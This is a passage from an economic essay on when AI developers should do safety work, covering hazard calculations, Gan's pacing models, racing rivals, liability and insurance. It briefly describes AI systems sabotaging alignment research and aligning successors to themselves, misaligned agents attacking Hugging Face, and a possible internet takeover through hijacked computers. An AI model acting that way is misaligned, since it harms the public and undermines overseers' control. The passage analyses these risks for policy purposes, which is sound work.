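| 2% decays, and later damage is $0 or $40 a ton | $1.330 billion | $0.824 billion | Wait, by $0.506 billion |

The saving from waiting is the same in each row because society always keeps its $2 billion for ten years and has an even chance of never spending it. The decision reverses only because slower decay makes the damage last longer.

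In *What We Know and Don't Know about Climate Change* (2020), Pindyck writes that we don't know which force is stronger for the real climate. Sims writes that the economic irreversibility is often larger, and re-examines that result for a case in which damage becomes irreversible past a tipping point that society can still avoid.

Climate research also shows that waiting doesn't always reduce uncertainty. According to Pindyck, uncertainty about how strongly temperature responds to carbon dioxide increased between the United Nations climate panel's reports of 2007 and 2014. Anyone who had waited those seven years to learn the answer would have borne the consequences of the delay and been less sure what to do.

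A single safety evaluation costs very little compared with rebuilding an energy system, so its sunk cost is a weak reason to wait. The comparison fits better for a research programme that takes up a large share of a developer's staff and computing power for years.

### Adding a hazard to the repair example

In the single-currency example, waiting led by 36.4 person-days before counting interest (the extra work that the old module causes). Now suppose that leaving the work undone for a year carries a probability *h* of an irreversible loss *L*, which would arrive at the end of the year. At a 10% discount rate, waiting wins only if

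$$\frac{h \times L}{1.1} < 36.4, \qquad \text{that is, if } h \times L < 40.$$

The exposure must therefore stay below 40 person-days. For a loss of 10,000 person-days, about 45 years of one person's work, *h* must be below 0.4%.

| Size of the loss (person-days) | Highest yearly chance at which waiting still wins |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4% |
| 10,000 | 0.4% |
| 100,000 | 0.04% |
| 10,000,000 | 0.0004% |

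Interest on the debt counts against the same 40-day allowance. If the old module also wastes 24 days over the year, only 16 days remain to cover the risk of irreversible harm, and the probability limit for a loss of 10,000 days drops from 0.4% to 0.16%. If there is no interest but doing the work now would remove only half the risk, the limit doubles to 0.8%, because acting now prevents less harm.

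The calculation assumes that the danger ends after a year, because the team then either does the work or retires the module. If the team instead kept using the module without doing the work, it would remain exposed, which strengthens the case for acting now.

Gan uses the standard method to convert hazard rates to a probability. The monthly rates add up to a cumulative hazard *H*, and the probability of at least one disaster is 1 − *e*<sup>−*H*</sup>. A rate of 1% a month gives a cumulative hazard of 0.12 over a year and a probability of about 11%. At that rate, a team facing a loss of 10,000 person-days would reach its 0.4% limit in 12 days.

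### Why doubt about the loss doesn't favour waiting

A wider spread in the possible benefits of the rewrite made waiting more attractive, because the team could skip it if they learned that the benefits would be too small.

Now suppose the loss is spread in the same way, with *h* at 0.4% and *L* equally likely to be zero or 20,000 person-days, instead of 10,000 for certain. The exposure is 40 in both cases, so the uncertainty about *L* adds nothing to the value of waiting. The team can't decline a loss that occurs while it waits, and it learns how large the loss is only after suffering it.

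This is consistent with Pindyck's example, in which a wider spread in future damage favoured waiting, because the uncertain damage there comes after the ten-year wait, when society can still adopt the policy. The damage during the wait is known in advance. Waiting was valuable because society might learn that the future damage is small and save its $2 billion, which Pindyck calls a "good news principle". A developer benefits from uncertainty in this way only if the harm would come after its decision date and it can learn about that harm without first causing it.

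Uncertainty can even be a reason not to wait. Suppose a more capable model makes an attack both more likely and worse, so that *h* and *L* are either 0.1% and 2,000 or 0.7% and 18,000, with equal probability. The averages are still 0.4% and 10,000. But the exposure is 2 person-days in the mild case and 126 in the severe one, an average of 64, so the team should act. Multiplying the two averages would have understated the exposure at 40.

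All these comparisons assume that only averages matter. People who dislike risk will pay more than the average loss to avoid a disaster, as they do when they buy insurance. Pindyck considers this a strong argument for cutting emissions early.

### Losses too large to average

For a loss of 10 million person-days, the team should wait if the yearly chance is one in a million and act if it is ten in a million. No record of past incidents is long enough to tell those two chances apart, so the decision depends on a guess. Pindyck describes a similar "Catch-22" for the climate, in which the uncertainty that makes insurance valuable also prevents anyone from measuring its value precisely.

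Treating the loss as infinite doesn't help, because any chance of catastrophe, however small, then makes a choice's expected loss infinite. Waiting carries such a chance, but acting may too. For instance, a careful developer that slows down might let a careless one take the lead. The calculation then couldn't rank the two choices.

Gan defines catastrophe as humans irreversibly losing control of AI. He considers a cap on the monthly risk of catastrophe instead of putting a price on it, and he reports the cost to customers separately. This lets readers judge the tradeoff without agreeing on what a catastrophe is worth. In his scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 75% if a developer moves at full speed from automated coding to systems better than top human experts. Doing safety research first lowers the chance to 8% but costs customers 13% of the value of five years of AI services.

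The figures come from judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and from an assumed productivity of safety research, which nobody has measured. A regulator would still need to estimate the hazard to enforce the cap, but that is one uncertain number instead of two. The regulator could set the cap by asking how large a chance of disaster the public would accept.

### Learning by waiting and learning by use

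Three recent economic models deal with how fast society should adopt a technology that might prove harmful. The option in these models is to delay adoption, not safety work. Their recommendations differ largely because they are based on different assumptions about how people learn.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that knowledge comes with time, however few people use the technology. A disaster may or may not lie ahead, and each year without one makes it less likely that it ever will. When it strikes, some industries can't switch back to the old technology. An industry should adopt the new one only if

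$$\text{extra output this year} > \mu \times \lambda \times \eta \times \text{loss if stuck}.$$

*μ* is the current belief that a disaster lies ahead, *λ* is its yearly rate of arrival if it does, and *η* is the chance that the industry can't switch back. In the illustration, these start at 20%, 5% and 50%, which multiply to a 0.5% chance per year of being stuck. For the least dangerous industries, the harm from being stuck would equal 50 years' output, so the new technology would have to produce 25% more than the old one to justify adoption at the start. After 20 years without a disaster, *μ* falls to about 8% and the required advantage to about 11%. If the new technology's output grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one's, it is 13% ahead by then, and these industries should already have adopted it.

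The more dangerous industries follow, and full adoption takes about 40 years. If the new technology grows faster still, at 3.8% a year instead of 2.6%, full adoption takes almost 60 years, because a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it, and its long-run benefits are so large that a short delay hardly reduces them. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that their results depend on very uncertain inputs, and that measuring damage as lost output may not suit a risk to human survival.

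Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls their assumption "lab learning" and also examines the opposite case, in which people discover harms only by using AI. The model has two periods, and wider use of AI in the first makes people more likely to discover any harm before the second.

Suppose full use of AI brings a benefit of 1 in each period, but also damage of 3 if AI is harmful. Suppose also that a benefit in the second period is worth 90% of the same benefit today. The best level of use in the first period is then as follows.

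| Chance that AI is harmful | No learning | Learning by use, reversible | Learning by use, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Full use | Full use | 59% |
| 35% | None | Full use | 46% |

(The percentages come from maximising Gans's expression for expected value, because the 2024 draft's formula for the best level contains an algebra error.) If people can stop using AI after bad news, the prospect of learning is a reason to try it immediately, even if they expect a small initial loss. If they can't stop, the prospect of learning makes optimists more careful and pessimists more willing to experiment. When the learning happens in the lab, early use teaches nothing extra, so the prospect of learning never speeds up adoption and may slow it.

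Some AI harms can be found before release, but others may only appear in use. Gans notes that laboratory tests work well for products such as drugs, but can miss harms that depend on how large numbers of people change their behaviour. Anthropic found coordinated espionage by watching real users, but developers can test a model for dangerous biological knowledge without releasing it to the public.

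*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models both learning by waiting and learning by use. Learning may also require both, as when a side effect becomes visible only after a technology has operated at large scale for some time. In the model, scaling up is irreversible, and the regulator doesn't know everything the company has learned or how far the company's interests differ from the public's.

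Their solution is an "adaptive speed limit", a cap on how much the company may scale up in each period, which the regulator revises as evidence arrives. They prove that this policy gives the best worst-case result. When the technology has a finite number of possible levels, it is also the only such policy that the regulator would never have reason to abandon later. A company that goes slower than the limit can still stop at a lower level if bad news comes.

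| Model | Learning by waiting | Learning by use | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Lensman | Yes, at a fixed rate | No | Adopt gradually |
| Gans | Only in the lab-learning version | Yes, in the main version | Depends on reversibility and on the initial belief |
| Koh and Sanguanmoo | Yes | Yes | Cap the speed, and revise the cap |

Koh and Sanguanmoo don't say where the limit should be. They think the 2023 public call for a six-month pause in training the largest models looks premature in hindsight, because stronger systems had done no significant harm and people had learned a great deal from them. That outcome is weak evidence about the original decision, since people often take a bad risk and escape unharmed.

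All three models assume that information arrives without effort. That assumption fails for a developer that postpones its evaluations or monitoring. If its monitoring catches only a tenth of the warning signs, full release in Gans's model yields no more information than well-monitored use at a tenth of the scale, but creates ten times the exposure.

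## Does safety work get easier if it is left until later?

A postponed refactoring usually takes more work as the surrounding code grows, but a postponed alignment study may take less. Suppose a study would take 100 researcher-days now but only 40 next year, when better AI tools can run most of the experiments. The interest, meaning the growth in the work required, is then minus 60 researcher-days, and a developer that counts only its own costs should wait. But its models would be less protected during that year, and the tools may arrive late or prove untrustworthy.

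This reasoning applies only to research meant for future models, not to tests of a model already in use.

### Reasons to wait

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2014) argued that people are "nearsighted" about distant dangers. Early researchers may study the wrong danger or the wrong remedy, or struggle with something later tools will make easy. Ord thought it plausible that specific research in 2014 had less than a tenth of the value it would have later. General preparation was different because an hour spent recruiting people to the cause could produce a hundred hours of later work, whatever that work turned out to be.

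Ord's advice assumed that there was plenty of time. The median expert in a survey he cited gave even odds of roughly human-level AI by 2040. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. If this forecast is right, nearsightedness is now a weak reason to wait.

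Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, also thinks the right time has come. He writes that slowing AI in 2023 made little sense because models then couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people significantly. He compares studying their alignment risks to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and believes an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. His view of 2023 is convenient for a company that kept building models throughout, but it is plausible for research on deception, which needs a model that can deceive.

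In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom puts the best time later still. He expects a "safety windfall" once developers have the first system with full human-level abilities, because researchers can then study the real system and use it in their work. Progress soon slows because the easiest discoveries come first. The table applies the rates in one of his scenarios to a system that starts with a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe.

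| Stage after the system exists | Length | Yearly fall in risk | Risk at the end of the stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very fast progress | 0.3 years | 70% | 13.9% |
| Fast progress | 1 year | 25% | 10.5% |
| Moderate progress | 5 years | 5% | 8.1% |

In this scenario, Bostrom's best plan is to hold the system back for 1.3 years, until the end of the second stage, and then deploy it. If the system were still five years away, with risk falling by 5% a year until then, he calculates that people should get it immediately if they can and still pause for 1.3 years before deploying it.

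Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today. During a long delay, many of them would die of diseases that superintelligence might cure. Anyone who also cares about future generations has more reason to wait for a safer system. Bostrom also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

Bostrom's plan depends on evaluations too. When he adds periodic safety tests, the expected result improves in all eight of his scenarios. In one, the tests lengthen the average pause from 1.5 years to 3 and lower the risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, they allow a launch two years sooner at a slightly higher risk. His argument therefore supports doing more research between building the system and releasing it, not after release.

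### Reasons not to wait

Safety research that starts late can't protect anyone from the models that come before it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did little economic damage, but Amodei worried in September 2026 that within six to twelve months, a more capable group of equally misaligned agents could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. He thought the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

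Some research also has steps that must be done in order. Builders can't put up the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth, however many of them there are, and Ord thought deep research might be similar. He was least sure of this argument, and the business examples he knew of suggested starting at most a couple of years ahead. In 2014 that left decades to spare, but if the most dangerous systems are only a year or two away, a project that needs two years should already have begun.

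AI helpers might do some of the steps faster, but developers have to be able to trust them. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) warns that AI systems may become able to sabotage AI research and align the next model to themselves. It also says that time late in development is more valuable because the available AIs are smarter. These claims can both be true because the systems most able to help with alignment research are also the most able to corrupt it.

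A developer might also be unable to take the late pause it planned. The pseudonymous writer CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, infers from Anthropic's behaviour that the company intends to race to the most capable AI it can control, then use its lead for alignment research. CA23 expects that lead to be less than a month, in which case Bostrom's 1.3-year pause would require competitors to stop as well.

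In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small". He wants development to slow down but rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, replies that making the risks very small would require many years of slowdown, even if AI speeds up safety research. They disagree mainly about how much a month of that research reduces the risks.

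### Gan's model

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, makes that productivity the central unknown in a model of one AI developer. The model covers the period from the first AI that fully automates software engineering to one that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. That period lasts 18 months at full speed.

At full speed, the developer gives 45% of its computing power to customers, 50% to capability research and 5% to safety research. Its total computing power doubles every six months, and better models speed up capability research further, so half of the capability gain comes in the last three months.

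Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, *S*, which protects every later model. Extra computing power speeds up this research, but with diminishing returns. Raising safety research's share of computing power from 5% to 100% gives it 20 times as much, but learning becomes only 2.74 times as fast.

Safety knowledge reduces state hazard (from running the current model) and step hazard (from advancing to a stronger one) in the same proportion:

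$$\lambda = \left[h(F) + k(F)\,\dot{F}\right]e^{-S}$$

Here *λ* is the monthly hazard rate, *F* is capability, *Ḟ* is how fast capability rises, *h* is the state hazard per month, and *k* is the step hazard per unit of capability gained. Each increase of 0.69 in *S* halves the hazard.

A regulator wants to promise two things before anyone knows how productive safety research is. One is a risk ceiling, a monthly hazard that the developer may never exceed. The other is a development deadline, which requires every level of capability to arrive no more than 12 months later than it would have at full speed. The deadline is meant to stop a foreign rival from taking the lead, but the model doesn't include the rival.

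### Can the regulator keep both promises?

Gan caps the hazard at 0.0492 a month, or about a 4.8% chance of catastrophe each month. Without any safety knowledge, the final model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, which would cause a catastrophe after about 11 days on average. Safety research must therefore cut the hazard by a factor of about 57, or 5.8 halvings.

If all computing power goes to safety, *S* grows by 0.236 a month at the productivity Gan assumes, so the research takes at least

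$$\frac{\ln(2.82/0.0492)}{0.236} \approx 17.2 \text{ months}.$$

The developer has 30 months, the 18 it would take at full speed plus 12 of permitted delay. Research must therefore be at least 0.57 times (17.2/30) as productive as Gan assumes, or the developer cannot keep both promises. The real minimum is higher, because 0.57 leaves no computing power for building the models.

In Gan's practical plan, the developer learns first, putting all its computing power into safety for 12 months and leaving capability where it is. Its total computing power quadruples in that time, so it can then follow the full-speed development path with 12.5% of its computing power instead of 50%, reaching each level of capability exactly a year late and giving safety the other 87.5%.

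Both promises hold under this plan if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as assumed. At that productivity, the first year adds 1.96 to *S* and the next 18 months add 2.78. The total of 4.74 cuts the hazard about 114-fold. The plan needs twice the earlier 57-fold cut because the developer is still advancing when it reaches the final model, and so faces step hazard too. If productivity is between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan can't say whether any plan would work.

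If research is as productive as assumed, learning first leaves a 2% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed. At the lowest productivity at which the plan works, its risk is 8%. Keeping to the ceiling alone gives much less protection, since a developer that stayed exactly at the ceiling for all 30 months would have a 77% chance of causing a catastrophe, which is worse than going at full speed.

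Customers would get nothing for 30 months. Gan estimates that they would lose 13% of the value of five years of services, a modest share only because most of that value comes after service resumes. Over two years, they would lose all of it. A regulator who could rule out productivity below the assumed level could choose a plan that takes less from customers, with 7.5 months of learning and then 39% of computing power for customers. Customers would then lose 4.1% of the five-year value, though still about half of the two-year value, and the risk would be 8%.

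### Where the inputs come from

Five of the main inputs are judgments by the AI Futures Project. It offered the risk figures in its August post "for the sake of example".

| Input | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Length of development at full speed | 18 months | AI Futures Project |
| Risk of catastrophe at full speed | 75% | AI Futures Project |
| Risk if the government caps each company's risk | 40% | AI Futures Project |
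| Number of leading companies | 3 | AI Futures Project |
| Permitted delay | 12 months | AI Futures Project |
| Division and growth of computing power | 45%, 50% and 5%; doubles every six months | Gan's illustration |
| Effect of a month of safety research at the usual 5% share | Removes 8.3% of all later hazard | Gan's calculation from the 75% and the 40% |

The last row matters most, and nobody has measured it. Gan assumes that the government's cap would work like a 12-month pause at the start, then calculates how productive safety research would have to be to lower the risk from 75% to 40%. If the AI Futures Project had guessed 60% instead of 40%, safety research would look much less productive.

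The 75% is also higher than most estimates. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates were 5% to 10%, although the surveys covered different periods and outcomes. A lower figure doesn't change the 0.57 or the 0.69, because Gan lowers the ceiling in proportion. In the model, the danger ends once the final system exists, so the 8% leaves out anything that goes wrong afterwards.

### When is it better to learn later?

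The value of pausing for a month can be expressed as the hazard it removes:

$$\text{value} = \text{monthly learning} \times \text{hazard still ahead} - \text{hazard while waiting}$$

At the start, with safety research at its usual share, this value is 0.0861 × 1.386 − 0.00235, or about 0.117. It is positive because the weakest models are fairly safe to run and nearly all the hazard that new knowledge could reduce is still to come. It turns negative after about 16 months, when the current model is dangerous and little hazard is still to come.

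That calculation assumes that safety research stays equally productive and its results never become obsolete. Gan relaxes both assumptions for a 12-month pause in which all the computing power for capability research goes to safety research instead.

| Productivity of safety research on the final model, compared with the first | Early knowledge that still works on the final model | Best month to start the pause | Risk if it starts at once | Risk if it starts in the best month |
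|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Three times | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| The same | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Three times | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

Learning later is clearly better only in the bottom row, where later research is more productive and early results lose half their value. Even there, waiting nine months lowers the risk by only three percentage points. Bostrom's illustrative windfall is much larger than Gan's threefold rise, and a sharper rise would strengthen the case for a late pause.

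The timing also has to keep the hazard below the ceiling. Under the assumptions in the bottom row, an immediate pause would have to last 35.5 months to keep the hazard below 0.0492, far longer than the deadline allows. If the regulator accepts a ceiling of 0.15 a month, a 12-month pause works only if it starts between months 13.5 and 15.8. An earlier pause yields too little knowledge that still applies to the final model, and a later one begins after the developer has exceeded the ceiling.

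An early pause can lower risk even when researchers learn nothing from it. As Gan explains in a companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the developer then passes through the dangerous levels of capability faster and spends less time at each. In the main scenario, such a pause lowers the risk by almost five percentage points if it comes at the start and lasts 12 months. This result is fragile because it assumes that each advance is equally dangerous however quickly the developer makes it, whereas many people worry that a pause might lead to a reckless sprint afterwards.

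### Ceilings or limits on computing power?

Enforcing a ceiling requires measuring the hazard. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case that a model capable of serious harm is safe, and that auditors under pressure might approve dangerous models anyway. He compares the approach to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may be weaker than the driver thinks. The AI Futures Project published his post in November, three months after calling risk limits its best guess at the ideal regime.

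A limit on computing power is easier to check. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that limiting capability research to 15% of computing power from January 2027 would delay the fastest period of AI progress by about a year. They think a year would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use it to agree on something more durable.

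In Gan's terms, such a cap fixes the dates but leaves the risk uncertain, and a ceiling does the reverse. If safety research is half as productive as assumed, one version of the ceiling delays development by 25 months, past the deadline. If safety research achieves nothing, a limit on capability research increases the risk, because the developer spends longer running each dangerous model.

The voluntary measures so far gain much less time. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay to its next training run would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues. Anthropic is also experimenting with a 14-day wait before it uses a new model for AI research. Lifland expects this wait to delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept it up throughout the period of fastest progress.

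### How much does AI speed up safety research?

The best direct evidence concerns failures that researchers can already measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave ten problems to automated researchers built from Claude Opus 4.8. The problems included deception, flattery and obedience to prompts designed to bypass safeguards. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained a model for about 30 minutes and used the test scores to improve the method.

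The best automated methods beat those of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The automated methods also worked on a test the agents hadn't trained against, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Starting the agents from human ideas didn't improve their results. Researchers given months might still do better, but the study shows that AI can already do useful alignment work with little guidance.

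Chen and colleagues chose problems with objective tests partly for safety. They cite an argument by Bowkis and colleagues that automated researchers can be dangerous on tasks that people can't judge well, because errors can go unnoticed. frmsaul (2026) similarly argues in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* that AI can work on any problem with an easily checked score, even if nobody trusts the AI, but that people still have to decide which scores matter. It is also hard to devise a score for whether a safety method will keep working on smarter models, which may be what a developer that puts off alignment research most needs to know.

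OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by September the company had an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI hopes to have a full automated researcher, which could also work on alignment, by March 2028. People still set the priorities and judge the results.

Evidence about AI research as a whole is more dramatic. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic said it might soon meet its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already met it.

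This doesn't show that safety research has become twice as productive. Even if it has, faster capability research leaves less time for it. To extend Gan's scenario for illustration, suppose AI halves the 17.2 months of safety research to 8.6. If the developer still had 30 months, the research would need to be only 0.29 times as productive as expected. But if AI also halves the full-speed development time to 9 months and the permitted delay to 6, the developer has only 15 months, and the required productivity returns to 0.57 times the expected level.

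## Who gains from the delay and who bears the risk?

A software team mostly pays for its own technical debt, but an AI developer that releases a model before finishing the safety tests can keep the early revenue and leave most of the loss to a hospital that criminals attack with the model's help. The developer's customers also gain from an early release, but the hospital may not be one of them. (Worked figures in this section are illustrative unless they come from a named source.)

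### A loss larger than the company

Suppose that postponing some safety work for a year is worth 40 to a company, the break-even figure from the repair example, but carries a 1% chance of costing other people 10,000. The expected loss is 100, more than the delay is worth, so the company should do the work now. Even if the law makes the company pay for any harm it causes, it can't pay more than its assets. If those are 1,000, its own expected loss is only 10, so it waits.

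In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) analysed companies that can't pay court-ordered damages in full. Such a company can lose no more than its assets, so liability beyond that amount has no further effect on its decisions. It may therefore take up activities that are too dangerous, and take too little care in them. His example is an electricity company with $100 million in assets that is considering building a nuclear plant, where an accident could cost billions.

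The company in the worked example would do the safety work now only if it had at least 4,000 to lose. If it had less to lose, it would defer the work whether the disaster would cost other people 10,000 or 10 million.

The legal rule also matters. Under strict liability, a company pays for any harm it causes. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took too little care. Shavell found that a negligence rule reduces the problem. Suppose safety work lowers the chance of disaster from 6% to 1%. For a company with assets of 1,000, the work cuts the expected payment from 60 to 10 under strict liability, but from 60 to zero under negligence. If postponing the work is worth 55, the company will do it only under the negligence rule. But a court would have to decide how much care was enough, which is hard for alignment work because researchers have no settled way to measure whether it has succeeded.

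### What developers already pay for

The figure of 1,000 may be too low. A company that causes a disaster can also lose its future profits if customers leave or a regulator shuts it down. If those profits are worth another 4,000, the company's expected loss rises to 50 and it does the work at once. On this argument, developers already bear much of the cost of their delays through reputation, customers and the law.

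Anthropic's IPO filing gives the argument some support. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that the company disclosed a $1.5 billion copyright settlement that its insurance didn't fully cover, an investigative demand from the US Federal Trade Commission, and uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover other parties' losses without limit.

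The argument is strongest for harm that victims can trace and the company can survive. Copyright owners can often show which company copied their work, but a hospital may never learn which model an attacker used. Anthropic also warned in the filing that a catastrophe could exceed what insurers can cover, so Shavell's limit can still apply to a very valuable company.

### When a rival might go first

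A company with 5,000 to lose does the safety work because the work is worth 50 to it and postponing is worth only 40. If a rival would take customers worth 30 while the company did the work, postponing is worth 70, and the company postpones. Society gains nothing from the extra 30, because the rival wins what the company loses. Competition also makes it less attractive to hold back a finished model to learn more about it.

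In real-options theory, pre-emption means acting early to stop a rival from going first. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, cites a 2002 result by Weeds that two rivals may both hold back if the technology is uncertain enough. In that earlier work, a firm whose investment fails loses only what it spent. Tan asks what happens when a failure harms everyone.

In his model, two rival companies or countries are close to deploying a very powerful AI system. The first to deploy pays *I* and has a probability *q* of winning a prize *V*. If the system fails, each rival loses *D*. In the simplest version, the other rival gets no share of the prize.

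$$\text{First: } qV - (1-q)D - I \qquad\qquad \text{Second: } -(1-q)D$$

The disaster term is the same in both expressions, so going first is better whenever *qV* is more than *I*, however large *D* is. Suppose *I* is 10, *V* is 50, *q* is 90% and *D* is 1,000. Going first is worth −65 and going second is worth −100, so each rival would rather deploy at a loss than let the other go first.

With these figures, a rival would rather go first than second once the prize is worth about 11, but it can't expect a profit until the prize is worth about 122. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region". If *D* doubles, the bottom of the range stays at 11 and the top rises to about 233, so a worse disaster widens the range without deterring anyone from going first.

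A developer that considers itself more careful than its rival has a further reason to hurry. If it puts its own chance of success at 90% and its rival's at 85%, going first lowers its expected disaster loss by 50. It would pay the 10 and deploy even if the prize were worth nothing.

These results depend on the assumption that the rival will deploy anyway. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead models two firms that watch each other's progress and can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and a disaster becomes possible only when the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of that research. In the main analysis, the firms race when the danger is low and pace themselves when it is high. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome can last. Shared danger can therefore restrain rivals who can see each other's progress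 and have time to respond.

Because the firms count only their own profits, the danger may have to be considerable before both prefer to slow down. Suppose profits would grow by 10% a year if both firms raced, and by 4% if both kept pace with safety research. By Fudenberg and Koh's formula, two evenly matched firms would both prefer permanent pacing only if racing carried an effective hazard rate above 6% a year. People who stand to lose more than profits would want the firms to slow down at a much lower hazard rate.

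Experiments with people also suggest that a developer's position in the race affects its safety choices. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development over at least five rounds, after which the game had a 20% chance of ending each round. Falling behind led to unsafe choices. Executives with shareholders and lawyers may behave differently from participants in a short game.

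### A race among three developers

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) adds rivals to Gan's earlier model of an 18-month period of AI development. Three developers each choose how much computing power to devote to capability research. Finishing early improves a developer's odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any one developer ruins all three.

A developer accepts another month of delay only if the delay reduces the cumulative hazard by at least

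$$Nr + \kappa(N-1)w = 3 \times 0.0025 + 0.075 \times 2 \times 0.5 \approx 0.083.$$

*N* is the number of developers and *r* is the monthly discount rate. With three developers, each counts only a third of the hazard it adds, so *r* is multiplied by *N*. *κ* measures how much a month's lead improves a developer's odds of winning, and *w* is the share of the industry's value that depends on winning. Under a common rule, all developers slow down together and none falls behind, so a month's delay is worthwhile to them if it reduces the hazard by 0.0025. When they are racing, they require a reduction 33 times as large to accept the same delay.

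| Situation | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 18 months | 75% |
| Three developers, but speed doesn't help to win the prize | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule for all three | 69 months | 6% |
| A common rule that allows at most 12 months of delay | 30 months | 47% |

If only one developer slows to the pace of the 69-month rule, the risk falls only to 57%. This reduction is 27% of what the rule would achieve if it bound every developer.

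Gan chose *κ* rather than measuring it. He set it at the value that would make three racing developers spend half their computing power on capability research, the share he had already assumed. The model therefore shows how strongly the prize would have to attract developers to explain such a race, but not how strongly it does attract them. The 69-month rule almost stops capability research and leaves out what customers would lose by waiting. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, a common rule lowers it to about 4%, so coordination still helps, but there is less risk to remove.

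### Would liability or compulsory insurance help?

Tan proposes that developers put up a deposit before deploying, and forfeit it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate. He calculates that a deposit of twice *D* would make a rival act in their joint interest. He concedes that nobody could post twice the cost of a global disaster, but argues that a smaller deposit would still discourage some unsafe deployments.

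In his formula, the developer loses the deposit only if the system fails, but in his description, the developer loses it for any uncertified deployment. Under the rule he describes, a much smaller deposit would be enough (200 instead of 2,000 in the worked example), because a developer who deployed without certification would be certain to lose it. The scheme would then depend mainly on whether the certifier could tell a safe model from a dangerous one.

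Compulsory insurance could also make a company face losses beyond its own assets. Few companies with small assets would buy full cover voluntarily, because much of the premium would pay for losses they would otherwise leave to the victims. For a company with assets of 1,000 buying 10,000 of cover, that share would be nine-tenths. If the law requires full cover, its effect depends on whether the insurer can observe the company's safety work.

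| Company's position | Expected cost to the company of postponing the work | Choice when postponing is worth 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Assets of 1,000, no insurance | 10 | Postpone |
| Assets of 5,000, no insurance | 50 | Do the work |
| Full insurance, with no premium once the work is done | 100 | Do the work |
| Full insurance, with the same premium either way | 0 | Postpone |

Insurance makes the company with assets of 5,000 less careful if the premium doesn't depend on the work. Shavell proved this in 1986. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) compares compulsory insurance with a rule that companies must own a minimum amount of assets. Such a rule can keep out companies that could pay for the average harm they cause. Shavell's earlier paper gives the example of a chemical plant that might cause several million dollars of damage but has an expected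 loss of about $100,000.

An insurer can confirm fairly easily that a developer ran an evaluation. It is much harder, even for specialists, to judge whether the evaluation was good enough to find a dangerous ability.

### What insurers cover now

Until recently, ordinary business policies covered many AI losses because they didn't mention AI, which lawyers call "silent AI". In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard American liability policies, introduced optional clauses for generative AI. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) explains that one of these clauses excludes injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI. Insurers worry that AI can repeat a single mistake thousands of times. Lyons gives the example of a badly calibrated vision system that passes an entire production run of defective goods. Insurers also have little history of AI losses to use in setting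 prices.

*Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that these exclusions are spreading through general and professional liability policies. The market has no clear standard yet, and *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that policies that don't mention AI could lead to disputes over claims. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) proposes four government measures to help build an AI insurance market.

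Many of the affected policies belong to businesses that use AI rather than develop it. An exclusion leaves such a business to pay for the harm itself or try to recover the money from the developer. It also leaves insurers with no reason to charge less for a model whose developer has finished its safety work.

### Auditors by 31 December

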